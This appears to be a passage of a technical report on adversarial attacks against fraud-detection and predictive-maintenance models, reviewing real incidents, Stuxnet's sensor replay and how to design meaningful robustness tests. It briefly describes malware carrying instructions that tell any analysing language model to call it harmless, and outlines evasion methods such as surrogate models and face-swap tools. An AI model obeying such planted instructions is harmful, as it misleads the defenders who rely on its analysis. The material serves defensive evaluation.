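Researchers can prove that an attack works without proving that anyone outside a laboratory would bother with it. Recorded incidents help a bank or factory decide which attackers belong in its threat model, but some prove more than others. It helps to separate three grades of evidence:

- **Ordinary adaptation:** criminals change their behaviour to get past a control, whether or not a machine-learning model is part of it.
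- **Deliberate deception of a deployed model:** someone with a real motive gives a working model false input to cause a particular error.
- **Research attacks:** researchers use gradients or a surrogate model to work out an input that deceives the target.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that marks each case study as an "Incident" or an "Exercise". In the July 2026 edition, 12 of the first 18 cases are exercises. The "Incident" label on the other six needs checking, because one is a discovery by security researchers that the face-recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered. None of those 18 cases, or the 13 numbered 42 to 54, is an attack on a payment-fraud or maintenance model. The closest evidence comes from related systems such as login checks, face recognition and plant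 controllers.

### Criminals who copy the victim's device

Genesis Market was an online shop for stolen logins that police in many countries shut down in April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, it opened in March 2018 and offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers, including over 80 million sets of login details. It also sold device "fingerprints", which combine device identifiers with browser cookies and get past many websites' anti-fraud checks.

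Buyers received a custom browser that imitated the victim's. According to Europol, this let them log in without triggering checks for a new location, browser fingerprint or operating system. The UK's National Crime Agency says the most expensive packages gave access to online bank accounts, and that buyers may also have used victims' accounts to launder money.

This is strong evidence of ordinary adaptation, since criminals paid for a product designed to defeat anti-fraud checks and the shop stayed open for five years. The mutability mask should treat the features that describe the device and its location as at least partly changeable, because a thief who can buy the victim's fingerprint can alter them. A bank that relies on spotting unfamiliar devices should also test its detector on frauds in which those features have the customer's usual values.

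The published figures on Genesis Market count stolen data, not successful frauds. The agencies say that buyers copied victims' devices, but don't claim that they also imitated victims' usual amounts, recipients or payment times. Nor do they specify whether the defeated checks used machine learning or fixed rules. The case therefore supports a threat model in which the attacker controls device features, but not one in which the attacker calculates which payment would get the lowest fraud score.

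Splitting payments is a much older adaptation. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to split a sum to avoid the report. People who do this are responding to a published rule, so their behaviour doesn't show that they could find a model's hidden cut-off. Card testing, in which criminals make many small payments to learn which stolen card numbers still work, is similar. Criminals could in principle use the results to train a surrogate model, but card testing alone is no evidence that they do.

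### Deceiving face recognition

The clearest cases of deliberate deception concern identity checks. In Shanghai, a group registered a shell company and issued false tax invoices to clients. To pass the government platform's face check, it bought high-definition photographs and personal data on the black market and turned the photographs into videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a suspect described using a modified phone that sent the prepared video instead of a live camera image. Two people had run the scheme since 2018.

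This was an evasion attack on a working system. The group replaced the camera's output before it reached the model, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they knew the model's parameters or calculated a gradient. False data injection in a factory works the same way, with a sensor in place of the camera.

The size of the gain is less certain. Prosecutors valued the invoices at 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million, whereas MITRE records that the pair "fraudulently collect[ed]" $77 million. Neither figure is a safe estimate of the attackers' profit, because someone who sells false invoices does not necessarily earn the value printed on them. Yuan (2021), reporting a press conference by the same district's prosecutors on what appears to be the same case, adds that the group helped others get past face checks in payment, security and shopping apps. This makes the case more relevant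 to banks than if it had involved only the tax platform.

A later case shows that a successful deception can earn little. The OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people. He used face-swapping software to pass a financial platform's face check, accessed 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account. The summary gives neither the number of failed attempts nor a reason for the small sums. Other controls may have stopped larger transfers, or the accounts may have held little money.

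The ID.me case in MITRE's catalogue is harder to classify. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained forged driving licences with other people's details and photographs of himself in wigs. He then wore the same wig in the selfie that ID.me, an identity-checking company, compared with the licence. Both pictures showed the same man, so a face-matching model that accepted them was correct. The failure was in accepting the forged licence, which a bank would miss if it tested only its face matcher.

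*MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, December 2025) describes a demonstration by the internal attack team of iProov, a biometrics firm. The team used widely available face-swap and virtual-camera tools to complete an identity check under a false identity. The demonstration is weaker evidence than a conviction because it took place in a test environment and iProov has a commercial interest in the subject. But the Nanjing case suggests that criminals can already use similar tools against a live service.

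In all of these cases, AI or trickery helps the criminal open or get into an account. The model that scores payments runs later and uses different inputs. None of the reports describes a criminal using AI to choose payment amounts or times that would lower the fraud score. Anyone building a threat model for a payment detector can reasonably assume that some attackers have already passed the identity check, but needs separate grounds for assuming that they can also optimise their payments to avoid detection.

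### Attacks that researchers have carried out

Some research attacks have worked against commercial products. In a 2019 surrogate-model attack, researchers at Silent Break Security built a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to write malicious emails that the live filter let through. MITRE classifies the attack as an exercise. Trial emails cost almost nothing, unlike trial payments with stolen cards, so success against an email filter does not show that the same method would be worthwhile against a bank.

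In 2021, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors, knowing its features but not its internals. Most of the malware files they altered escaped detection. Carminati and colleagues' bank experiments would suggest a lower success rate for a grey-box attack like this. One likely reason for the difference is that malware writers can change much of a file's content, whereas a payer controls only a few fields of a transaction.

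Criminals have begun to target AI defences directly. In June 2025, Check Point Research found unfinished malware called Skynet that contained instructions for any language model analysing it to report that it was harmless. The instructions did not work on the models Check Point tested. This attempt was found outside the laboratory, but it has little bearing on a fraud detector that takes only numbers as input. It is more relevant to maintenance agents that read documents, which *ConfGuard* studied.

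There is less public evidence of poisoning. Around 2020, someone submitted many altered versions of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files. Some versions could not run but were still counted as part of the same ransomware family. MITRE classes this as poisoning by an unknown person. In 2016, users sent coordinated abuse to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Outsiders could submit data freely in both cases, but they have little influence over a bank's training data.

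### Stuxnet and the replay of normal readings

The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges separate uranium gas. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs two distinct attacks from the malware's code and information about the plant.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The malware first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings in the infected controllers, then replayed them in a loop, so that operators' screens and any automatic alarms received normal readings while it closed valves and the real pressure rose. The controllers' legitimate program kept running on the false readings, but its commands had no effect. Langner also believes, though he is not certain, that the malware changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that relief valves stayed shut.

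The later Stuxnet attack, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. It raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Many accounts assume this attack replayed recordings, but it did not. Because the malware suspended the normal control program, any screen reading the speed from the controller would have kept showing the last normal value. Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

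Langner argues that the attackers avoided sudden mass destruction and used the pressure attack to strain the rotors so that they would break early. The plant's centrifuges were already unreliable, so extra failures might have looked like ordinary wear, which is close to the aim of a suppression attack.

Langner's account of Stuxnet concerns screens, alarms and control programs, so it does not show that anyone deceived a predictive maintenance model. A model that took its pressure data from an infected controller would also have received the false readings and would probably have missed the extra strain, though one with an independent vibration sensor might have detected it. The physical result is also uncertain. Langner notes that nobody has published the number of infected controllers, and that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could have had another cause.

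It is unclear how far ordinary criminals could copy the attack. Langner argues that its tactics are generic and that similar attacks don't need a state's resources. His own account of the pressure attack weakens this claim, because that attack required detailed knowledge of the plant and could have failed after even a small change of configuration. The simpler speed attack supports him better. For most plants, an intruder who can freeze or replay a few signals is a more reasonable baseline than a state-backed attacker with that much knowledge, which is a worst case to test separately.

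### Vulnerable machine monitors

Weaknesses in monitoring equipment could give an attacker a way in. The Bently Nevada 3500 is a rack of electronics that monitors turbines, compressors, motors and generators for signs of trouble. Operators typically install it in refineries, petrochemical plants, hydroelectric stations and wind farms, according to Public Spectrum's *Nozomi Networks Labs unearths vulnerabilities in energy, machinery security*.

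CISA's *Baker Hughes Bently Nevada 3500* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, lists three flaws in one firmware version. An attacker could retrieve passwords stored on the device, read a login secret sent unencrypted with every request, or gain access by resending old network messages. The last flaw is called "capture-replay", but it gives an attacker access to the device, whereas Stuxnet replayed sensor readings to hide a fault.

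The severity scores are consistent with this, rating the direct effect on data integrity as "none" for the password flaw and "low" for the other two. The main danger is the theft of secrets. An intruder might be able to do more with a stolen password, but the advisory does not describe anyone altering readings. CISA knew of no public exploitation of the flaws when the advisory appeared in September 2023.

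Other monitors in the range have had similar problems. CISA's *GE Bently Nevada 3500/22M Improper Authorization Vulnerability* (2016) describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely. CISA's *Bently Nevada ADAPT 3701/4X Series and 60M100* (2022) warns that login details built into the software could let an attacker manipulate files, run code or stop the device from working.

These advisories show that the equipment that supplies data to a maintenance model can be an entry point. For a login flaw to lead to a missed repair, an intruder would have to reach the device's network and alter readings without triggering its range checks. The model would then have to raise its estimate past the alert limit, and the staff would have to trust it. A plant that uses one of these monitors should include the entry point in its threat model and test the remaining steps.

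### What silence means

None of these incidents is an adversarial attack on a predictive maintenance model, though such an attack may have happened, and one may have been published elsewhere.

Victims have good reasons not to disclose attacks. A public report could alarm customers and insurers, expose weaknesses the plant has not yet repaired, or start a legal dispute with a supplier. Some victims may not know they were attacked. A bearing that fails after a suppression attack looks much like any other failed bearing, so the attack may go unnoticed unless somebody compares the stored readings with an independent record.

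Stuxnet shows how long an attack can go unrecognised. Someone submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Researchers identified it only after the second, less stealthy version was discovered in 2010. Langner thinks the early version might never have been discovered without the later one.

A lack of reported attacks is good evidence that none happened only if an attack would probably have become public. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that someone has or hasn't attacked a maintenance model. If such an attack would have a 90% chance of becoming public, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the engineer's estimate from 50% to 9%. If the chance is only 10%, the same search lowers it to 47%.

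Public cases are also a biased sample. The Shanghai, Nanjing, ID.me and Genesis Market cases all became known through police or prosecutors, so they show the methods of people who got caught. More careful attackers may use better methods, but a lack of reported cases is not evidence that they do. Simple tricks have worked often enough that many criminals don't need gradient-based attacks.

A bank's threat model should start with the adaptations that criminals are known to use. The bank should also test against optimised payments as a harder case and report those results separately. A plant has fewer precedents, so it should judge an attacker by whether the access is real, whether someone would have a motive and how much harm a missed failure could do. It should also state that the attack on the model itself is an assumption.

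## Setting up a robustness test whose result means something

Most ready-made software for robustness tests comes from image recognition. With its default settings, it can count attacks on payment data or sensor readings as successful when they would fail in practice, and miss attacks that would work.

### What image tests take for granted

An image classifier normally picks the class with the highest probability. With only two classes, that amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. Banks usually set the cut-off for fraud models far below 0.5, because frauds are so rare in the training data that the models give nearly every payment a low score.

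Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* when they used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks. The attacks stopped as soon as a fraud's score fell below 0.5, and the early results were poor. Suppose a bank reviews every payment that scores above 0.05. An attack that lowers a fraud's score from 0.62 to 0.45 counts as a success in the library, but the bank still reviews the payment.

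Using the right cut-off to count the results is not enough, because the attack itself has to aim for it. One attack in the library, called ZOO, searches for a record that is close to the original and also has a low value of

max(log p_fraud − log p_genuine, 0)

where p_fraud and p_genuine are the model's probabilities for the two classes. This expression reaches zero at a fraud probability of 0.5, so the search gains nothing by going lower. Cartella and colleagues had to replace the expression and build the real cut-off into two other attacks as well.

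Image attacks also treat all inputs alike, because every pixel has the same range and an attacker can change each one independently. A payment mixes amounts, dates and addresses, and the system sets some fields itself, such as the discount on an online purchase. A small change to an image is one that is hard to see, but when Cartella and colleagues measured the size of a change, they gave more weight to fields that human reviewers often check.

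### A loan record that has to add up

The earlier loan of €10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of €332.14. An attack that changes columns independently, as if they were pixels, might lower the amount to €9,000 and leave the instalment alone. The model may well accept this record, but recalculating the instalment exposes it, because €9,000 on the same terms gives €298.93.

A tester can discard such records after the attack (post-hoc filtering) or repair them while it is running. To repair a loan record, the software recalculates the instalment from the current amount, rate and term after each step. The next step then starts from a consistent record and can adjust for the new instalment. If the tester repaired only the finished record, the new instalment might push the risk score back up when the attack had no steps left to lower it.

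An applicant may not be able to produce every valid record. Cutting the rate to 0.5% and the instalment to €304.22 satisfies the formula, but the lender sets the rate. The tester therefore has to check feasibility (whether the record obeys the rules) separately from mutability (whether the applicant can change the altered fields).

### One attack, run four ways

Zeng and colleagues published FraudBench in August 2026 to measure how much these choices change a result. It covers the four financial datasets described earlier and three kinds of model: a neural network with two hidden layers, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and logistic regression.

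In the main experiment, they attacked the neural network with the PGD variant described earlier, at a budget of ε = 0.1. They ran the attack in four ways and kept the data, the trained model and the budget the same:

- Unconstrained: the attack may change every column, and invalid records count.
- Filtered: the same attack, but only the valid records count.
- Repaired: the software corrects the record after every step. On Lending Club it recalculates the instalment. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it restores each category, so that a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.
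- Repaired and frozen: the software also blocks changes to inputs that the attacker could not control.

The European card data served as a control. Its anonymised columns leave no rules to check, so filtering changed nothing and the PR-AUC stayed at 0.598. The table gives the results for the other datasets, averaged over three runs. A "valid change" is an altered record that changes the model's prediction and satisfies all the rules the researchers coded.

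| Attack | Lending Club: PR-AUC | Lending Club: valid changes | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: valid changes | Sparkov: PR-AUC | Sparkov: valid changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Filtered | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0 | 0.626 | 0 |
| Repaired | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| Repaired and frozen | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

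Filtering left 3.7 valid changes against the Lending Club model, and repair raised the count to 2,071 within the same budget. The lower count makes the model look almost invulnerable, but it came from an attack that was bad at producing valid loans. An applicant who fills in consistent figures would not have that problem.

The PR-AUC after filtering is even less informative. On IEEE-CIS it is 0.433, the same as before the attack, although the attack produced essentially no valid records. The scoring presumably used the original records in place of the rejected ones, in which case 0.433 only measures performance without an attack.

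Freezing inputs had opposite effects on Lending Club and IEEE-CIS. Zeng and colleagues also report the share of all changed predictions that were valid, which lets us calculate the totals. On Lending Club the total was about 2,830 both before and after they froze the immutable inputs, so the attack didn't need those inputs to change predictions. Repair had corrected the instalment but left other rules broken, such as the rule that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. After freezing, all the changed predictions were valid, probably because the attack could no longer break these rules by altering credit bureau data such as the account counts.

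On IEEE-CIS the total fell from about 198 to 4. The neural network relied on inputs that the attacker could not control, so freezing them removed almost all of the attack's power. This result depends heavily on the mutability mask, which Zeng and colleagues call conservative. If any of the opaque IEEE-CIS columns follow from the payer's own transactions, they should count as derived, and the figure of 4.3 valid changes would understate the attacker's influence.

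According to the paper's formulas, the repair of categories also prevents the attacks on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov from ever switching a category. Suppose a record has 1 in the Visa column and 0 in the Mastercard column. Within a budget of 0.1, the attack can move these values only to 0.9 and 0.1. The repair then sets the larger value back to 1, so the card remains a Visa at every step. A real fraudster can use a different card or buy a different kind of product, so a tester should add such switches as separate moves and limit how many the attacker may make.

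### How the protocol changes the choice of model

To compare the three kinds of model, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's scores and so also works on trees. They ran it unconstrained and filtered, but not with repair. These are the PR-AUC values on two of the datasets:

| Model | IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | IEEE-CIS, filtered | Lending Club, unconstrained | Lending Club, filtered |
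|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.367 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first without constraints and last after filtering, while XGBoost moves from last to first. On Lending Club, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost after filtering. A bank using the filtered results would therefore choose a different model from one using the unconstrained results.

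Neither ranking is a good basis for that choice. The unconstrained scores include damage from impossible records. The neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores before any attack, which suggests the filtered ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. A ranking under repair with frozen inputs would be more useful, but FraudBench does not yet have one for these three models under Square Attack.

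Testing with Square Attack alone would have made XGBoost look robust on the European card data, where it kept a PR-AUC of 0.774. A partial check with HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's yes-or-no decisions, brought the PR-AUC down to 0.002. HopSkipJump looks for the nearest record on the other side of the cut-off and has no fixed limit on how much it changes a record, so larger changes may explain part of the difference.

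### Limits of the FraudBench figures

The count of valid changes includes changes in either direction. The Lending Club test set has roughly 26,800 loans, of which about 5,400 ended in default. The 2,832 changes could mean that the model accepted about half of the defaulters as good borrowers, or they could be mostly good borrowers whom the model now rejects, which no applicant would want. A lender needs a separate count of the defaulters the model accepted.

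The PR-AUC has a similar problem. Its value of 0.105 on Lending Club is below the 0.20 expected from a random ordering, and an attack can push it that low by raising the scores of good loans as well as lowering those of bad ones. In a more realistic test, only fraudsters or bad borrowers would alter their records.

The budget is in standardised units instead of money, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that future tests base it on the attacker's costs and profit. Three runs are few, especially for the European data, which has only a handful of frauds in the test set. The researchers split records at random instead of by date, so a model can learn from payments made after those it is tested on, which a detector in use cannot do. The repaired and frozen results cover only the neural network, although many banks use boosted trees. None of this weakens the main finding about filtering, because a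 rise from 3.7 to more than 2,000 is far too large to come from chance in three runs, but the figures are not estimates of how often a real attacker would succeed.

### Translating epsilon into sensor units

Maintenance tests usually rescale each sensor too, so an ε of 0.1 has no physical meaning until somebody converts it. If the developers divided each reading by the sensor's standard deviation in the training data, the largest permitted change is

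Δ = ε × standard deviation of that sensor

If each sensor's readings were rescaled to a range from 0 to 1, the tester multiplies ε by the difference between that sensor's highest and lowest training values. The table uses invented figures to apply the first formula to a compressor like the one in the earlier threat model.

| Sensor | Standard deviation in training | Permitted change at ε = 0.1 | Normal sensor noise | Change ÷ noise |
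|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing temperature | 6 °C | 0.6 °C | 0.3 °C | 2 |
| Oil pressure | 0.2 bar | 0.02 bar | 0.02 bar | 1 |
| Outlet temperature | 8 °C | 0.8 °C | 1 °C | 0.8 |
| Vibration | 1.5 mm/s | 0.15 mm/s | 0.05 mm/s | 3 |

The same ε keeps the change to outlet temperature within the noise but allows a vibration change three times as large as the noise. A tester who wants changes that are equally hard to notice should therefore set a separate limit for each sensor. A result at one ε is less useful than results at several sizes of change, from half the noise to the largest change the plant's checks would accept.

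The standard deviation can also mislead when a machine runs under several operating conditions. Ramasso and Saxena noted in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (2014) that two of NASA's four standard engine datasets contain six operating conditions, which mask the effects of faults. Suppose a temperature has a standard deviation of 30 °C across all conditions but only 3 °C within each one. An ε of 0.1 then permits a shift of 3 °C, which is a full standard deviation within any one condition. Scaling the readings separately for each condition avoids this.

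### Scoring late and early errors differently

Unlike RMSE, the score NASA used for a 2008 competition on simulated engine data penalises late predictions more heavily than early ones, and the penalty grows exponentially with the error (NASA, *Prognostics Data Challenge*). Ramasso and Saxena trace the scoring function to *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues.

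Let d be the estimated remaining useful life minus the true one. In the form that researchers generally use, each engine adds

e^(d/10) − 1 if d is zero or positive (late)

e^(−d/13) − 1 if d is negative (early)

and the score is the sum over all engines. A perfect model scores zero.

| Size of error | Penalty if late | Penalty if early |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cycles | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 cycles | 6.4 | 3.7 |
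| 50 cycles | 147 | 46 |

Anyone using the score should check that the smaller divisor, 10, applies to late predictions. Swapping the divisors would penalise early predictions more than late ones, which contradicts NASA's description.

A suppression attack makes predictions late and a false-alarm attack makes them early, so this score penalises suppression more heavily. But its constants do not represent any operator's costs. It penalises a 20-cycle error only 1.75 times as heavily when the prediction is late, which is far too little if a late prediction could mean an engine failure in flight.

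The exponential also lets one engine dominate the result. The best entry on the competition's test set scored 512 over 218 engines, according to Ramasso and Saxena. A single estimate 63 cycles late would add 544, more than doubling that score. Since the score is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of engines, and dividing by that number makes test sets easier to compare.

Developers can improve the score without making the model harder to deceive. Two of the competition's winning teams capped their estimates, one at 130 cycles, which limits the penalty for very late predictions. A cap does not stop an attacker from moving an estimate just past the alert limit, so the test should report the number of missed alerts next to the score and count false alerts separately.

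### Telling accidental faults from attacks

Sensors also drift, freeze and lose data when nobody is attacking them. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict future values when their past readings contain such faults. The data came from a wind turbine, an air-quality station, an electricity transformer and road sensors. None of the models predicted remaining useful life, so the results are only indirect evidence about predictive maintenance models.

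The benchmark has eight kinds of fault. A sensor may drift by up to 0.75 standard deviations of the training data, receive random noise of up to 1 standard deviation, or show a single spike of up to 7.5. It may also freeze for the whole input window, or all sensors may lose up to half of the window. The other faults shrink the signal or distort its timing. For each fault, the researchers divide the average squared error with the fault by the error without it, then report the highest of the eight ratios. When a GRU predicted the transformer's oil temperature six hours ahead, noise multiplied its error by 5.6.

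Windmann and colleagues left out attacks designed against a particular model because every model had to face the same faults. A good result in their benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can withstand an attacker, even though the permitted drift is more than seven times an ε of 0.1. Random errors partly cancel out, while an attacker chooses every change to push the estimate in the same direction. Mode and colleagues' aircraft window contains 1,680 readings. In a linear model with equally large weights on that many readings, deliberate changes move the output about 41 times as far as independent noise of the same typical size.

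An accident and an attack can leave identical data. A reading may freeze because the sensor broke or because an intruder wants to hide wear. To test for accidents, a tester can freeze sensors at random times and report the average error. An intruder would choose the sensor and the moment that hide the most wear, so the attack test should search for the worst combination of the two that the threat model allows.

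Robustness to attacks does not guarantee robustness to faults. Windmann and colleagues found that training on PGD attacks made models less sensitive to faults on the air-quality and wind-turbine data but more sensitive on the traffic data. A plant should test its models against both attacks and faults and report the results separately.

### A checklist for judging a test report

Even careful experiments are hard to compare when their set-ups differ. Ramasso and Saxena's *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset* examined 40 publications that used NASA's engine data and concluded that not all comparisons between them were valid. By their count, only 11 used the full training and test sets, and others tested on engines from the training set. Robustness tests can differ in more ways, such as the attack, the budget and the list of mutable inputs.

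The checklist below applies to both sectors unless a row is limited to one. An unsatisfactory answer on validity, mutability or direction usually makes the headline figure unusable, while unsatisfactory answers on most of the other questions call for wider error margins or another test.

| Topic | What a good report contains | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who attacks, what they know and how many attempts they get | Only a label such as "black-box" |
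| Validity | An attack that keeps records valid while it runs | Invalid records count as successes, or the tester only filtered them out afterwards |
| Mutability | A list of mutable, derived and immutable inputs, with reasons | The attack changes seven-day sums or credit-bureau records directly |
| Direction | Frauds accepted as genuine, or failures missed, as a separate count | One total for all changed predictions |
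| Cut-off | Results at the real review capacity or alert limit | A default cut-off of 0.5, or only an average error |
| Size of change | Limits in euros, degrees or bar, compared with normal variation | Only a value of ε |
| Choice of attack | Several attacks, including some that work on the model in use | A gradient attack on boosted trees, or a single attack that failed |
| Amount of data | The number of frauds or failures in the test and the spread between runs | A precise percentage based on ten frauds |
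| Data split | Later payments, or different machines, in the test set | Records from the same machine in both training and test sets |
| Ordinary performance | The same measures before and after the attack | A small drop from an already poor score |
| Sensor faults | Separate results for accidental faults and deliberate changes | Random noise as the only "attack" |
| Defence | A test by an adaptive attacker | The attacker does not know that the defence exists |
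| Comparison | The same data, split, measure and budget for every model | Scores copied from other papers with different set-ups |

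## Testing a fraud detector with altered payments

A tester can avoid impossible records by altering only the raw payment and letting the bank's own software calculate the other features. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, use the term "attack propagation" for carrying a change through to the aggregated features. The Milan study of 2020 did the same with bank transfers, and its results show how much the assessment of a detector depends on what the tester counts.

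### How the Milan attack picks its payments

Carminati and colleagues had two sets of real transfers from the same banking group. The older set has 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers from January 2012 to August 2013. The newer set has 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. Both sets contained only genuine transfers, and the researchers added the synthetic frauds. They trained the bank's detectors on the October to January data and used the February data for the attacks.

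The black-box attack has five steps:

1. **Train a surrogate.** The attacker trains a random forest on the older dataset, using a guess at the bank's features.
2. **Propose payments.** The attacker's plan fixes the amount, which leaves the time to choose. A count or sum over a past window changes only when a payment enters or leaves that window, so the attack tries only the moments just after such a change. With 18 past payments and windows of an hour, a day, a week and a month, there are at most 90 such moments.
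3. **Compute the features.** The attacker combines each proposed payment with the victim's January payments.
4. **Discard the risky ones.** The attacker drops every payment that the surrogate flags as fraud.
5. **Submit the rest.** The real detector calculates its own features, which differ from the attacker's, and scores the payments.

The surrogate's cut-off in step 4 controls how cautious the attacker is. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer payments to submit, but the bank should catch a smaller share of them.

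Every submitted payment is a consistent record, and a thief who controlled the account could choose the payment's amount and time. The sums are less realistic, because the plans involve taking €50,000 to €100,000 from each victim. Many customers do not have that much, and a daily transfer limit could stop some of the payments.

### Six detectors and three plans

The thief plans 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 victims in scenario 1, 10 payments of €10,000 from each of 160 victims in scenario 2, and 5 payments of €15,000 from each of 320 victims in scenario 3. Carminati and colleagues write that they kept the total sum equal across the scenarios, but only the number of planned payments, 1,600, is equal. The totals are €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, so the amounts stolen are not directly comparable.

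Four of the six detectors are standard models: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and logistic regression. The fifth, an active-learning system, ranks payments by how unusual they are and trains a random forest on analysts' verdicts. The sixth is Banksealer, which the bank already uses. The table shows the black-box results, averaged over ten runs. An attack means all the payments from one victim's account, and the bank catches it by flagging at least one of them. The first column of figures gives the share of ordinary synthetic frauds that each detector missed in validation.

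| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Scenario 1: payments passed | Scenario 1: attacks caught | Scenario 3: payments passed | Scenario 3: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
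| Banksealer | 89% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

In their abstract, Carminati and colleagues report an evasion rate (the share of submitted payments that pass) of 60% to 100%. Six of their 69 results are below 60%, four for the random forest and two for the active-learning system, which let through only 45% in one test.

Banksealer already missed 89% of ordinary frauds (first column), so a pass rate of 75% to 95% is no evidence that the surrogate helped the thief. The analysts had set it mainly to flag foreign transactions, and the simulated thief connected from a domestic address. A useful control would be to submit the same amounts at random times, without consulting a surrogate, and compare the pass rates. The study has no such control, so it cannot separate the effect of the attack from that of an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

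### Why repetition exposes the thief

In scenario 1, the random forest passed 63% of the thief's payments but caught 93% of the attacks. The thief makes many payments from each account, and the bank needs to catch only one of them.

The surrogate approved 58.5% of the planned payments, so the thief submitted 20 × 0.585 = 11.7 payments per victim on average. If each had an independent 63% chance of passing, the chance of all of them passing would be

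0.63^11.7 ≈ 0.0045

or less than one in 200. The same calculation for all three scenarios gives these figures for the random forest:

| Scenario | Payments submitted per victim | Payments passed | Attacks caught if payments were independent | Attacks actually caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 63% | Over 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 60% | 92% | 84% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 62% | 81% | 68% |

As the thief makes fewer payments, the share of attacks caught falls by 25 percentage points, but the pass rate hardly changes. Most of the difference between the scenarios therefore comes from how many payments the thief makes.

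The bank caught fewer attacks than the calculation predicts because payments from one account are not independent. They share a history, so a detector tends to catch several from one customer and none from another. The extreme case is Banksealer, which caught 5% of payments in scenario 1, all from 6% of the victims. It flagged about five in six of those customers' payments. The number of payments also varied between victims, and a thief who submits only one or two is more likely to escape.

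A tester should therefore report both rates and the number of payments per victim. The pass rate is a suitable measure when a thief makes one payment from each stolen account. If the thief returns to the same account and the bank blocks it after the first alert, the share of attacks caught is more relevant.

### How much money leaves first

Catching an attack does not mean preventing the loss, since the alert may come after several successful payments. The study's figures for stolen money appear to take this into account, although its formula does not. The formula multiplies the number of passed payments by the amount of each. For the random forest in scenario 1, this gives

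1,600 × 0.585 × 0.63 × €2,500 ≈ €1.47 million

but the reported figure is €650,507. For logistic regression, which caught no attacks in that scenario, the formula gives €2.34 million and the reported figure is €2.33 million. For the active-learning system, which caught every attack, the two figures are €1.26 million and €0.34 million.

The gap grows with the share of attacks caught, which suggests that the researchers stopped counting at the first caught payment, though they do not state this rule. If they did stop there, the thief in scenario 1 took about €8,100 per victim, or roughly three payments, from the bank with the random forest before the first alert. In scenario 3, the thief took about €25,300, or fewer than two payments. The larger payments also gave the thief a larger share of the planned total, at 34% compared with 16%.

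### What more knowledge bought

Carminati and colleagues repeated the tests with the other three attackers from their knowledge scheme. The white-box attacker's surrogate was an exact copy of the detector. Each cell in the table below gives the random forest's results for scenarios 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Attacker | Payments passed | Attacks caught | Stolen, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 63%, 60%, 62% | 93%, 84%, 68% | 0.65, 2.72, 8.08 |
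| Black-box with data | 57%, 57%, 59% | 95%, 83%, 66% | 0.54, 3.33, 6.33 |
| Grey-box | 65%, 52%, 65% | 92%, 93%, 66% | 0.70, 2.78, 8.27 |
| White-box | 100%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1.58, 4.98, 7.70 |

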